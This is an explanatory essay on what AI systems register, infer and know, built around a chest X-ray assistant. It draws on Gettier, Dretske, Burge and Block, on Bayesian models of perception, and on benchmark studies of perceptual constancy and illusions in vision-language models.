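# What AI systems register, infer and know

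## What do registering, inferring and knowing mean for an AI system?

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, where it comes from and how it differs from a lucky guess. Philosophers developed it to describe people, but its distinctions have become useful for artificial intelligence (AI) as well, because many AI systems now combine images, documents and measurements with what they learned in training and answer in ordinary sentences. Such an answer may only record that a signal came in, or it may draw a conclusion that goes beyond the signal or make a claim to knowledge. Anyone who has to act on the answer needs to tell these cases apart, but the wording often doesn't make the difference clear.

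Consider an assistant that reads chest X-rays. A hospital sends it the film of a patient with a cough, and the assistant's output contains four statements:

1. An image file arrived.
2. There is an opacity in the left lower lung.
3. The patient probably has pneumonia.
4. It is known that the patient has pneumonia.

### What each statement needs in order to be right

The claim that a file arrived is true if the system received a file, which can be checked in the server's log without looking at the image. It is true even if the image doesn't show a chest. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) released about 30,000 films for a pneumonia detection contest, and some of them were abdominal images, according to *Unsupervised Deep Anomaly Detection in Chest Radiographs*.

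An opacity is an area that looks whiter than the lung around it because something there absorbs more X-rays. The statement about it is right if the film shows such an area, the area is in the lung and not in tissue in front of or behind it, and it lies low on the left. Other people can check this against the same film. For the RSNA set, one to three radiologists sorted each image, and they marked 7,106 of 29,684 as having an opacity suspicious for pneumonia. Getting the position right is a separate task. When Google Research and Google DeepMind tested their medical model MedGemma 1.5 4B on drawing boxes in chest X-rays, its boxes overlapped the reference boxes by 38% on average (the shared area divided by the combined area), up from 3.1% for the previous version (*MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report*, 2026).

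Pneumonia is an infection, so the third statement is about the patient's body, and the film is only part of the evidence for it. Fluid, a tumour or tuberculosis can whiten the same region. *Application of deep learning methods* excluded patients with such conditions and counted a case as pneumonia only if the patient had symptoms and a clinical diagnosis as well as the radiologist's finding. *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* used a stricter standard. It counted a case as pneumonia if a radiologist had read the film as positive, the patient had received antibiotics, imaging within seven days after treatment showed improvement, and the patient was clinically better at a follow-up visit. Three of those four conditions concern events after the film was taken, so they could not have been read from it.

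The word "probably" makes the statement less demanding. On the most natural reading, the statement is right if the evidence makes pneumonia more likely than not, even if the patient turns out to have something else. Doctors often cannot give more than a probability. In *Accuracy of C-reactive protein, procalcitonin, serum amyloid A and neopterin*, a study of elderly patients, senior physicians set the reference diagnosis afterwards, using the scans, nearly all the laboratory results and the final outcome. They still expressed it as a low, intermediate or high probability, and the main analysis counted "intermediate" as pneumonia.

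"It is known that the patient has pneumonia" drops the "probably", so it is true only if the patient has the disease. It also requires a knower, which the sentence doesn't identify. The knower could be the assistant, the radiologist or the hospital, and each has different evidence.

Radiologists have tried to keep words for what a film shows separate from words for what causes it. The Fleischner Society, a body of chest imaging specialists, prefers the term "opacity" to "infiltrate". Davidoff explains in *Finding*, an entry in an online teaching collection, that the society discourages "infiltrate" because it mixes an observation on the film with a disease process. But Bankier (2024) cites inconsistent use of some terms as one reason for the latest revision of the *Fleischner Society Glossary of Terms for Thoracic Imaging*.

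The data used to train and test models are labelled less carefully. *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks* groups pneumonia, consolidation (air spaces that have filled with fluid or other material) and infiltrate under "lung opacity", which merges the diagnosis with the observation. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* describes a large public set whose labels came from software that searched medical records, and in which later studies found errors. The choice of reference labels can greatly affect a model's score. MedGemma 1.5 4B had an F1 score of 89.5 out of 100 on five chest conditions, which did not include pneumonia, when radiologists had adjudicated the labels and the developers left out uncertain cases. (F1 combines the share of the model's positive answers that are correct with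 the share of real cases it finds.) It scored 41.5 on a different selection of films from the same collection, with the original labels and with every missing or uncertain label counted as "absent".

### How input reaches the model

Most current systems of this kind are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. A detector first measures how much radiation has passed through the chest. Hospital software stores the measurements as a grid of brightness values, and other software resizes the grid to fit the model's input, which is 896 by 896 pixels for MedGemma.

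The image then goes to the image encoder, a neural network that turns pixels into lists of numbers. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the steps for Gemma 3, the general model that Google adapted into MedGemma. The encoder divides the 896-by-896-pixel image into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. This gives a 64-by-64 grid of 4,096 patches, each with its own list of numbers. The model then averages the lists in each block of 4 by 4 patches, which leaves a 16-by-16 grid of 256 lists. A linear projection converts these lists to the length that the language model uses for pieces of text. The resulting lists are called visual tokens, a token being the unit in which a language model processes its input. The software places them in the prompt beside the tokens of the written instruction.

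The details differ between model families. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) explains that Alibaba's Qwen3-VL merges each two-by-two block of image features into one token and also feeds visual tokens from several layers of the encoder into corresponding layers of the language model. Outsiders cannot trace the path from image to language model in some commercial systems. *MedGemma vs GPT-4* (2025) notes, for example, that OpenAI has not disclosed the design of the image encoder in GPT-4 or GPT-4o.

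Up to this point the system has only registered something, meaning that its state changes in a regular way with the input. This involves no claim about the world. Engineers decide in advance which differences can register. For CT scans, the MedGemma 1.5 team mapped tissue density onto three colour channels, and the blue channel covers only the range from 0 to 80 on the standard density scale. Two tissues at 100 and 200 therefore have the same blue value, and the difference between them reaches the model only through the other two channels.

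The image is rarely the whole input. The context, meaning everything that the model receives for the present task, may include:

- **The prompt.** In training on CT and MRI scans, the MedGemma 1.5 team put the indication, the doctor's reason for ordering the scan, in the prompt and asked for the findings as output. A model trained in this way writes about the image in the light of what a doctor already suspected. The system in *Radiology Report Generation with Layer-Wise Anatomical Attention* (2025), by contrast, receives the image alone.
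- **Retrieved documents.** *A Disease-Aware Dual-Stage Framework for Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2025) adds similar earlier cases with their reports, which means that some of the text in the context concerns other patients.
- **Tool results.** A blood value that the assistant looks up in the patient's record also enters as text.
- **Another model's draft.** In *TransXplainRRG* (2026) an image model drafts the report and a large language model then rewrites it in a consistent structure.

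Training left something different in kind in the model's weights, the numerical settings that training adjusts and that then stay the same from one patient to the next. The *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) lists 231,483 examples of chest X-rays with free-form reports from one public collection, and version 1.5 added 605,732 from a hospital system in India. None of these examples concerns the patient with the cough. Training on them leaves regularities in the weights, such as how consolidation tends to look and how often a given finding occurs. These regularities give the model a prior, an expectation it has before it receives the present film. People often call the contents of the weights "stored knowledge" for convenience, but that should not settle whether the model knows anything.

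The regularities include habits of the people who wrote the reports. *RadJEPA* (Khan, Husain and colleagues, 2026) warns that training on image-text pairs can carry over reporting bias from clinical narratives. One such habit is comparing an X-ray with an earlier one. The MedGemma team removed mentions of change over time from the X-ray reports used in pretraining. Without such a step, a model could plausibly learn to write "unchanged since the previous examination" about a patient who has never had one.

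### Why the four statements look alike

The sources are already mixed by the time the language model produces its answer. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how image vectors in Qwen 2.5 VL enter the context the same way as word vectors, and the part of the model that writes the text draws on both. This part writes one token at a time. At each step, it uses the whole context and the weights to compute a probability for every entry in its vocabulary (about 262,000 entries in MedGemma), and the software picks one.

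This procedure does not record what led to the chosen word. A patch of the image may have raised the probability of "opacity", but so may the doctor's indication, a retrieved report about another patient, or the frequency of the word in training. The text also doesn't show how much more probable the word was than the alternatives. At temperature zero, the setting Google used to test MedGemma on medical tasks, the software always takes the most probable token, so a word that narrowly beat its rival looks the same as one that had no serious rival. The word "probably" does not by itself reveal this difference, since it is one more token, and the model learned its use from radiologists' writing.

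The same is true of the most modest of the four statements. When the surrounding software prints "file received" from its log, the line records an event. But a language model that writes "an image file arrived" is predicting plausible text, and it can write this even when no file arrived.

### Belief, truth, justification and warrant

Philosophers usually start from a three-part analysis to explain what the claim to knowledge adds. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge*, a person knows a proposition if and only if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it.

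Truth depends on how things are, whether or not anyone can prove it. Belief here means outright belief, which is firmer than high confidence. A doctor who thinks pneumonia is likely does not yet believe, in this sense, that the patient has it. Some philosophers doubt that knowledge requires belief. Colin Radford imagined Albert, who thinks he is guessing in a history quiz but gets most of the answers right because he once learned them and never forgot. Radford held that Albert knows the answers without believing them. Critics reply either that Albert tacitly believes them or that he does not know them.

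Justification, the reasons or grounds that support a belief, is required to exclude lucky guesses. The pneumonia study with the strict standard had a test set of 20 positive and 30 negative films. A program that printed "pneumonia" under every film would be right 20 times without grounds for any of its answers. The belief must also be based on the good grounds. In the encyclopedia's example, Ingrid has excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous but ignores it, and believes it is dangerous because a black cat crosses the street. Similarly, a patient's record might contain ample evidence of pneumonia while the assistant's answer depended on something else.

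"Know" may also have a weaker sense that requires only true belief. A teacher who wants to find out how many pupils know the capital of Austria counts those who answer "Vienna". Tests of medical knowledge for AI models work much like this. MedGemma 1.5 4B correctly answers 69.1% of the questions in MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, but this score doesn't measure whether the model had good grounds for its answers.

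The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology* (2005, revised 2024) lists perception, introspection (awareness of one's own mind), memory, reason and testimony (learning something from another's say-so) as sources of grounds. The assistant has a rough counterpart for most of these. The film corresponds to perception and the weights correspond to memory, while the referring doctor's note is testimony. But a person can perceive that there is an opacity only if there is one, although there can seem to be one when there isn't. An assistant that reports an opacity on a clear film has at best something like this seeming. People's memory retains knowledge they acquired earlier, but the weights retain traces of what other people wrote, which is arguably closer to secondhand testimony. The doctor who reads the output receives all of it as something like testimony.

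### A true and justified belief that is not knowledge

Few philosophers now think that justified true belief is enough for knowledge, largely because of Gettier's three-page paper *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963). Gettier began by assuming that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that justification for a belief carries over to whatever the person validly deduces from it.

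In Gettier's first case, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has told Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he is unaware of both facts. He believes his conclusion, it is true, and he has strong evidence for it. But it is true because of Smith's own appointment and coins, and his evidence was about Jones. Gettier therefore says that Smith does not know that the conclusion is true.

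The X-ray assistant can be in the same position. Suppose it marks a fold of skin as an opacity low in the left lung and concludes that the patient has pneumonia. The patient does have pneumonia, but in the right lung, where the film shows nothing. The conclusion is true and comes from a system with a good record on such films, but it was based on a skin fold that had no connection with the disease.

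Another of the encyclopedia's examples suggests that a true belief can fail to be knowledge even without a false intermediate step. James looks at a robot dog that nobody could tell from a real one by sight, while a real dog is hidden a few feet away. He correctly believes that there is a dog in the field, and arguably he didn't infer this from anything, since he simply looked. Luck can therefore keep a perceptual belief from being knowledge, as it can a deduced one. "Warrant" is a name for whatever turns a true belief into knowledge, and theories differ on what that is.

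Much of the disagreement is about whether a person must be able to tell that their grounds are good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* describes internalism as the view that justification depends wholly on what is internal to the thinker, usually what reflection can reach. Externalists allow other facts to count. The best-known externalists, reliabilists, ask whether the process behind a belief tends to produce true beliefs. The standard case against a purely external view is Laurence BonJour's clairvoyant Norman, whose power is completely reliable although he has no evidence that he has it. It leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York, and BonJour judges the belief unjustified. But people who accurately sort male from female chicks without any idea how they do it seem to some philosophers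 to know which is which. An X-ray model with an excellent record and no account of its grounds resembles both Norman and the chick sorters. Being inside the machine is not enough to make the model's weights internal in the relevant sense. Epistemologists count the acidity of a person's blood as external, even though it is inside the body, because reflection cannot reach it.

### Three tiers and their disputed borders

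| Tier | What it takes | In the X-ray example | Question it raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registering | The system's state changes in regular dependence on the input | The event behind "An image file arrived" | Did the output depend on this input at all? |
| Inferring | The system combines the input with other information and arrives at content that goes beyond it | "The patient probably has pneumonia" | What else went into the conclusion, and does it support it? |
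| Knowing | A claim is true, and someone holds it with warrant | "It is known that the patient has pneumonia" | Who knows it, and what makes it more than luck? |

"There is an opacity in the left lower lung" has no row of its own in the table because philosophers disagree about where it belongs. It may count as perception, which represents a thing or property in the world, accurately or not, on the basis of present input. Indirect realists think that people are directly aware only of appearances and derive their knowledge of outside objects from these, which would make perceptual knowledge closer to inference. Direct realists think that people can perceive the object itself and need no such derivation. Philosophers also disagree about whether perceptual experience has the kind of content that could support a belief or merely causes one, in which case it would be closer to registration. The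 boundary of knowledge is disputed too. Timothy Williamson explains justification and other cognitive successes in terms of knowledge, not the other way round. If he is right, the requirements for the bottom row of the table can't be defined by adding conditions to true belief.

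## What separates registering a signal from perceiving a thing?

Most people would agree that a thermometer registers the temperature but doesn't perceive the room. Philosophers disagree about what it lacks. Fred Dretske thinks the difference lies in what a system does with the information it receives. Tyler Burge thinks it lies in a perceiver's ability to represent the same size, shape or colour while the stimulation reaching it changes.

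### Dretske's definition of information

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, wanted a notion of information that applies to gauges and nerve cells as well as to people, and that doesn't depend on anyone interpreting the signal. Call the signal r, the thing it concerns s, a property of that thing F, and whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities k. The signal carries the information that s is F if and only if

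P(s is F | r and k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1.

A signal carries the information that s is F if it makes this certain when the receiver's earlier knowledge did not. Dretske's fuel gauge carries the information that he has some fuel left if and only if the probability of his having some, given the reading, is 1. A gauge that sometimes sticks above "empty" does not carry this information, even when the tank is full.

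A signal can match a fact without carrying information about it. In his example, the thermometer in his room reads 72°F, and his reader's room is also at 72°F. The thermometer carries information only about his room, because it would not read 72°F unless his room were at that temperature. The reader's room could cool down without changing the reading.

The same signal can inform two people differently because of k, what each of them already knows. A chess player who hears that her opponent's knight is not on a certain square learns where it is if she already knows that it could only be there or on one other square. Someone without that knowledge can only rule out the one square.

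Dretske requires a probability of exactly 1 because a lower threshold would let a signal carry two pieces of information without carrying their combination. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could make it 0.91 probable that a ball is red and 0.91 probable that it is large, and so carry both pieces of information. But the probability that the ball is both red and large might be below 0.9, in which case the signal would not carry that information. A lower threshold would also let information disappear between an original and a copy of a copy, and any threshold below 1 would be arbitrary. If someone draws a ball at random from a bag of 94 red and 6 white balls, nobody can know from this alone that the ball is red, so Dretske sees no reason to say that anyone has the information that it is.

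One objection is that no real instrument meets this standard, since a voltmeter's spring could weaken or a prankster could interfere with it. Dretske replies that engineers can calculate what a channel transmits only if they hold some conditions fixed, which he calls "channel conditions". Possible changes in these conditions don't count against the signal. He admits that deciding what to hold fixed is partly pragmatic.

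In the case of the X-ray assistant, the film carries the information that more radiation got through at one place than at another, as long as a working detector counts as a channel condition. The word "opacity" in the output is harder to defend. Dretske says that a person can't see that Jimmy has come home if it could have been his twin brother Johnny, even if Johnny rarely comes home at that hour. A skin fold that looks like an opacity is like the twin. Folds turn up on ordinary films, so it would be unreasonable to treat their absence as fixed. As long as the model confuses the two, its output carries at best the information that there is an opacity or a fold, even when there really is an opacity.

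### Analog and digital coding

Photographic film carries a great deal of information without perceiving anything. To explain what more perception requires, Dretske (1981), in *Sensation and Perception*, uses "analog" and "digital" in an unusual sense. A signal carries the information that s is F in digital form if it carries no more specific information about s, and in analog form if it does. The sentence "The cup has coffee in it" carries that information in digital form. A photograph of the cup carries it in analog form, because it also shows roughly how much coffee there is and what shape the cup has.

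Dretske then describes a device for novice drivers. A speedometer registers any of 100 speeds, from 0 to 99 mph, and a converter turns the reading into one of four tones that indicate when to change gear. The third tone sounds between 25 and 49 mph. If all speeds are equally likely, the speedometer's reading carries about 6.65 bits of information, and the third tone carries 2 bits, since it reduces 100 possibilities to 25. The converter classifies speeds by discarding detail, so the device responds in the same way to 32 mph and 43 mph. Dretske thinks a system must discard some information to recognise anything.

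Dretske classes sensory experience as analog and belief as digital because experience carries information that belief leaves out. Someone who glances at a playground may see 27 children and believe only that there are many. The belief that something is an apple leaves out its colour and size, which the experience of it includes. Dretske supports the distinction with George Sperling's experiments, in which people saw nine or more letters for 50 milliseconds and could name only three or four. Which ones they could name depended on a marker that appeared 150 milliseconds after the letters had gone, so information about the other letters must still have been available. Similarly, a child who doesn't recognise a daffodil may have better eyesight than her teacher. She needs to learn how to use information she already receives.

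In Dretske's view, the gear device neither sees nor knows anything. It can't learn to pick out a different range of speeds, and digital conversion alone doesn't produce a belief. He also holds that an internal state is a sensory experience only if it makes information available to something that can form beliefs, so "a system that cannot know cannot see". On this view, an image encoder does not see by itself. Whether the encoder and the language model together see depends on whether the language model has anything like beliefs.

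The distinction is useful even if that question stays open, because a model can fail at either stage. *Do You See Me* (2025) describes a test of whether multimodal models notice slight rotations of a square. Accuracy was zero for squares 7 pixels wide, half the assumed width of an encoder patch, and still zero at 28 pixels. The researchers conclude that performance depends on the object's size relative to the patch. But the score doesn't show which stage failed. The encoder may have produced nearly the same numbers for both orientations, in which case the rotation hardly registered. Or the numbers may have differed and the language model failed to use them, like the child with the daffodil.

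### Burge's constancies

Perception can be mistaken, but information in Dretske's sense is never false, since a signal can carry the information that s is F only if s is F. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, use the fossil of a Megalosaurus thigh bone to illustrate the difference. The fossil's size and shape depend on those of the bone, and a palaeontologist may misread them, but the fossil can't be wrong about the bone.

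Dretske explains error by appealing to functions. Through learning, an internal state can acquire the function of carrying the information that s is F, and a false belief results when the state later occurs although s isn't F. Burge objects that performing a function badly is different from being inaccurate. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) gives his example of an animal whose predator detector goes off too often. The false alarms might help the animal survive by making it stronger and more agile, but they would still be false. Similarly, a hospital could tune a screening model to flag every doubtful film, and the model would then do what the hospital wants even when its report is inaccurate. In *Perception*, Burge again distinguishes perceptual representation from the kind that information theory explains.

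His own account begins with the fact that the light reaching the eye is never enough to determine what is out there. A square table produces a different image on the retina from each chair around it, and a table of another shape could have produced any one of these images. People still see a single table whose shape doesn't change, an ability called shape constancy. Size constancy is the ability to see a car as the same size from near and far, and colour constancy is the ability to see a wall as white in sun and shade. Hearing has constancies too, since music from a loudspeaker can seem equally loud to someone walking away from it.

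Burge explains constancies by what he calls formation principles, which are regularities in how a visual system turns the pattern of light into a perception of something in the surroundings. They favour causes that are common in the environment over rare ones (some theorists describe this in terms of Bayesian probability). For example, tables that keep changing shape are rare, so the system tends to produce a perception of a table with a constant shape. The principles describe how the system works, as Kepler's laws describe how planets move, and the system doesn't contain them as rules that it looks up.

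Perception can also be accurate or inaccurate, because a system that goes from a pattern of light to one of its many possible causes may arrive at the wrong one. A state that merely follows the pattern is explained by the pattern alone, so there is nothing for it to get wrong. The Ames room, for example, is distorted but looks rectangular through a peephole. Burge considers constancies "certainly sufficient" for perception and conjectures that they are also necessary.

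### Are constancies enough?

Adams and Maher deny that constancy mechanisms are enough to separate perceiving a thing from registering a signal. They draw on the philosopher John Haugeland, who distinguished recognising something from merely responding to it. Recognition can be wrong, but a mere response can't, and it can equally well be taken as a response to any of several things. Adams and Maher argue that if mere sensory responses don't represent anything, constancy mechanisms are too similar to them to do so either. They add that a constancy mechanism by itself represents only in a derivative sense, as a fossil does when somebody interprets it.

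A camera with automatic white balance illustrates their objection. The camera corrects for the colour of the light, so a sheet of paper comes out white both in daylight and under a lamp. This looks like a simple form of colour constancy, yet few people would say the camera perceives the paper.

Burge can answer the camera example because his claim is about constancies in a sensory system. According to Adams and Maher, he also requires sensory states to have an evolved biological function. He also holds that perceptions belong to the whole animal, which uses them to eat, find its way and avoid danger. None of this is true of a camera. But this answer means that constancies alone are not enough for perception, since they also have to occur in the right kind of system.

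Other critics doubt that the line between registration and perception is as sharp as Burge needs. Foster and Nascimento argued in 1994 that the ratios between the responses of the eye's cone cells could in principle provide a basis for colour constancy. If something in the stimulation stays the same when the light changes, a system could achieve constancy just by registering it, and constancy would no longer separate perception from registration. One can reply that these ratios concern relations between colours, so they don't explain how a person sees the colour of a single surface, let alone its size or shape.

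Burge's more general defence is that we can explain everything a thermostat does without calling any of its states accurate or inaccurate, whereas vision scientists try to explain why people see some things correctly and others incorrectly. This is a reasonable way to tell clear cases apart, but it may not give Burge the natural division he wants, because we might also be able to explain a simple visual system completely without the notion of accuracy.

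If an evolved function is necessary, no vision-language model perceives anything, however well it does in tests. Applying Burge's criterion to machines means dropping this condition or letting training take the place of evolution. Even then, the criterion covers only part of what the X-ray assistant reports. Burge limits visual perception proper to a fairly small set of attributes, such as shape, brightness and colour, and thinks that representing something as a piano or a teacup takes further abilities. A perception could therefore have the content "a whiter area here" but not "pneumonia". The corresponding constancy would be an ability to represent the same tissue density on films with different exposures.

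### ConstancyBench

*Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 155 models for constancy of colour, size and shape, using a set of questions called ConstancyBench. Most of the images and videos were photographs or filmed scenes, 25 came from classic psychology experiments, and 5 were AI-generated pictures of geometric solids. The models answered without worked examples. The models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are not a guide to current systems.

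The paper reports 236 experiments in one place and 253 in another. The published scores are consistent with 236, made up of 50 items on colour, 30 on shape and 156 on size.

| Constancy | Mean accuracy | Gain per tenfold increase in parameters | Share of variation that model size accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 72% | 10 points | 11% |
| Colour | 59% | 10 points | 10% |
| Size | 58% | 13 points | 31% |

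Sun, Wang and colleagues conclude that shape constancy appears even in small models, whereas colour and size constancy depend strongly on scale. Their table supports only part of this. Small models do better on shape, and scale matters most for size, but colour depends on scale no more than shape does. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which has about three billion parameters, fits their conclusion, getting 87% of the shape items right, 53% of the size items and 38% of the colour items. But the even smaller Qwen2-VL-2B got 90% on colour, while the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL and OpenAI's GPT-4o both got 76%. The paper's text also lists GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro as above 90% overall, but their scores in the table are 84% and 79%. OpenAI's o1 has the highest overall score, at 91%.

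The lead for shape may reflect the questions more than the models' abilities. There were only 30 shape items, and most models did well on them. The researchers suggest that models can solve these items with simple geometric shortcuts. Success through such shortcuts would be weak evidence that a model can represent shape from any angle.

### A constancy mechanism or a learned answer?

Sun, Wang and colleagues ask whether the models are really insensitive to changes of viewpoint and lighting or whether their training data happened to include similar cases. A model could also have learned the answer along with the picture, because textbooks and websites explain that the plate is round and that the two grey squares are the same shade. It would then answer correctly without having perceptual constancy.

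One way to test whether a model perceives a picture or recalls the usual answer is to change the picture so that the usual answer becomes false. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* with 27 classic illusions and 15 models. Some illusions depend on constancies, as in the checker-shadow picture, where people see two equally grey squares as different because one seems to lie in shadow. In a typical original, two circles are the same size but look different because of the circles around them. In the altered version the sizes really do differ, and people notice this easily. The researchers also made matched versions without the surrounding patterns. They counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both when asked whether the two things were the same and when asked whether they were different.

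GPT-5 was right on 91.7% of the original illusions and 4.5% of the altered ones. Without the surrounding patterns, its accuracy fell much less, from 96.6% to 52.2%, so it could often detect a real difference when the picture no longer resembled a famous illusion. Claude Opus 4.1, by contrast, lost about 40 points with or without the surrounding patterns. Claude Haiku 4.5 did slightly better on altered illusions than on originals, 50.7% against 45.5%. The Qwen models were poor at noticing changes even in the plain versions, which Sun, Li and colleagues attribute to limits in how the models process images.

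They then told the models to ignore what they knew and compare carefully. On size illusions, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 64 points on the altered pictures and fell by 84 points on the originals. The researchers think the rise shows that the model can see the difference when it stops relying on memory. But the instruction may have made GPT-5 answer "different" almost every time, much as it had answered "the same" before, which would explain the figures equally well.

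To have a constancy, a system must give the same answer when only the viewing conditions change and a different answer when the thing itself changes. A model that always outputs "the same" would get a perfect score on a test that checks only the first requirement.

Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia (2026) come closer to checking both in *AppCon-Bench*, which uses newly rendered objects that have no well-known answer. They compared 12 open-weight models with 420 people. In the simplest task, participants see an object and choose which of two others is made of the same material, although the shape or lighting has changed. Guessing would be right half the time. People were right in 80.2% of cases and the best model, Qwen3.8-27B, in 77.0%, while LLaVA-1.6 was at chance. Qwen3.8-27B did slightly better than people when the lighting changed (79.9% against 77.3%) and clearly worse when the shape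 changed (74.1% against 83.1%).

This is better evidence of something like a constancy than a correct answer about a famous picture is. It is not conclusive, because many of the rendered materials have a surface pattern that a model might match while ignoring how the surface reflects light. In another task, the researchers showed pairs of objects and asked whether the material was the same. When the materials differed and Qwen3.8-27B reported a difference in both glossiness and metallic look, it still answered "the same" 39.5% of the time, compared with 14% for people. Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues do not assume that similar scores come from similar mechanisms, and they suggest studying the models' internal representations to find out whether they do.

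## Is perception already a kind of inference?

The light reaching the eye is never enough to determine what is in front of it, so the visual system must supply the missing information. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that it does so by inference, and that perceiving therefore uses concepts, as reasoning does. If he was right, anything that perceives also draws conclusions. Burge and the philosopher Ned Block agree that the visual system adds to the information in the light, but they deny that it does so by inference.

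### Unconscious conclusions

The German physicist Hermann von Helmholtz made the idea of perceptual inference famous in the 1860s. He wrote that the mental activities that lead people to infer that an object is in front of them are generally unconscious, and he called ordinary perceptions "unconscious conclusions". *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (Laukaityte and Colombo, 2025) points out that Helmholtz knew he was stretching the word "inference". Until then, an inference had been a conscious step in thought that followed rules. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that Ibn al-Haytham had the idea more than 800 years before Helmholtz.

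Many perceptual psychologists now express the idea in terms of probability, using Bayes' theorem:

p(h | e) ∝ p(e | h) × p(h)

Here e is the stimulation of the senses and h is a hypothesis about the surroundings. The prior, p(h), is the probability of the hypothesis before the stimulation arrives. The likelihood, p(e | h), is the probability of this stimulation if the hypothesis is true. Their product is proportional to the posterior, p(h | e), the probability of the hypothesis after the stimulation arrives.

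A disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom could be a bump lit from above or a hollow lit from below. Suppose that bumps and hollows are equally common, and that light comes from above 90% of the time. Both hypotheses fit the shading equally well, so only the priors distinguish them, and the posterior probability of a bump is 0.9. People do see a bump. *Bayesian Models of the Mind* (Rescorla, 2024) attributes this to a prior in their visual system that favours light from above. They aren't aware of this prior and can't control how the system uses it.

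The same approach explains some mistakes. Most objects move fairly slowly, so it makes sense for a visual system to expect low speeds. When a moving pattern has low contrast, the stimulation fits a wide range of speeds, so the prior has more influence. Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson built a model with this prior in 2002. It correctly predicts that patterns with low contrast seem to move more slowly, and Rescorla credits it with explaining a range of motion illusions that previously had no common explanation.

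### A range sensor with an expectation

A robot's range sensor reads 10 m to the nearest wall, with a variance of 4. (Variance is the average squared error, so the typical error is 2 m.) The robot's map gives a prior of 14 m, with a variance of 1. If the two errors are independent and follow bell curves, Bayes' theorem weights each value by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance:

estimate = (reading ÷ its variance + prior ÷ its variance) ÷ (sum of the two precisions)

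variance of the estimate = 1 ÷ (sum of the two precisions)

The estimate is therefore (10/4 + 14/1) ÷ (1/4 + 1/1) = 16.5 ÷ 1.25 = 13.2 m, with a variance of 1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8. *Towards a Computational Model of Reality* describes the same weighting in human perception and equates what people perceive with the posterior. On that view, the robot "perceives" a wall at 13.2 m, and four fifths of the weight in that estimate comes from the map.

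If the map is as accurate as its variance implies, relying on it reduces the average squared error from 4 to 0.8. An error arises if a later module treats the resulting 13.2 m as a new measurement and combines it with the same map again. The module then computes (13.2/0.8 + 14/1) ÷ (1/0.8 + 1/1) = 30.5 ÷ 2.25, or about 13.56 m, with a variance of about 0.44.

| | Distance | Variance | Weight of the sensor reading |
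|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor reading | 10 m | 4 | 100% |
| Prior from the map | 14 m | 1 | 0% |
| Estimate | 13.2 m | 0.8 | 20% |
| Estimate combined with the prior again | 13.56 m | 0.44 | 11% |

The variance has nearly halved although the robot has no new evidence. By the tenth use of the same prior, the estimate would be 13.9 m with a variance of about 0.1.

Double counting also hides disagreement. The reading and the map are 4 m apart, but their variances suggest a difference of about 2.2 m, which might be a reason to check whether someone has moved the wall. The later module receives 13.2 m and 14 m, and that 0.8 m gap is too small to suggest a problem.

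### Conclusions without premises

The robot's software stores 14 m and a variance of 1 as numbers, and an engineer can look them up. It is much less clear that the human visual system stores anything comparable. Springle (2019), in *Perception, Representation, Realism and Function*, reports that Burge's formation principles, for instance, are not rules that the system looks up, and that Burge denies that perceptual systems make inferences in more than a metaphorical sense.

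Burge (2014), in *Reply to Block*, compares the structure of a perception to that of a noun phrase. "That white patch" picks something out and characterises it, but only a full sentence, such as "That patch is white", expresses a claim that can serve as a premise. Burge reserves "propositional inference" for steps between states structured like a full sentence. This excludes the steps inside the visual system and the step from seeing the white patch to believing that it is white.

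Block (2023), in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking*, also ties inference to premises and conclusions. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nico Orlandi. A smoke detector works because smoke particles block light, but nobody would say that it uses this fact as a premise. Its makers built it to suit the fact. Block thinks the visual system may similarly suit the fact that light comes from above, without using it as a premise.

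Block also describes how cells in the retina can predict where an object is moving, a case in which biologists have found the mechanism. Light-sensitive cells activate the next layer of cells, and the activation spreads to neighbouring cells in that layer. If the object then reaches those neighbours, they send a stronger signal than they otherwise would. None of the states involved looks like a premise or a conclusion, and Block says that calling this process inference would make the word less meaningful.

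Part of the disagreement is about the word "inference". If it means only combining the input with other information to reach a result that goes beyond the input, perception may well qualify, and the robot's software certainly does. It remains open whether a regularity built into a mechanism counts as information that the system combines with its input.

### What each side would accept as evidence

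Block's test for real Bayesian inference is whether a system represents prior probabilities and likelihoods and computes with them. Behaviour that fits Bayes' theorem isn't enough, because other processes can produce it. In his example, adapted from Leahy and Carey, someone who has lost their keys looks first in whichever place is easiest to imagine, then in the next easiest. If places where they have often seen the keys are easier to imagine, the search will follow the probabilities even though the person never represents them.

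Block's most striking example is the pea plant. Dener, Kacelnik and Shemesh divided the roots of individual plants between two pots with the same average nutrient level. The level stayed constant in one pot and varied in the other. When the average was high, the plants grew more roots in the constant pot. When it was low, they grew more in the variable one. This fits a theory of sensible risk-taking, since a plant that would starve on the average level has little to lose by growing roots where the level varies. But plants have no nervous system, and nobody has found a representation of uncertainty in them. Block concludes that evolution could also have produced a visual system that behaves as if it represented probabilities without doing so.

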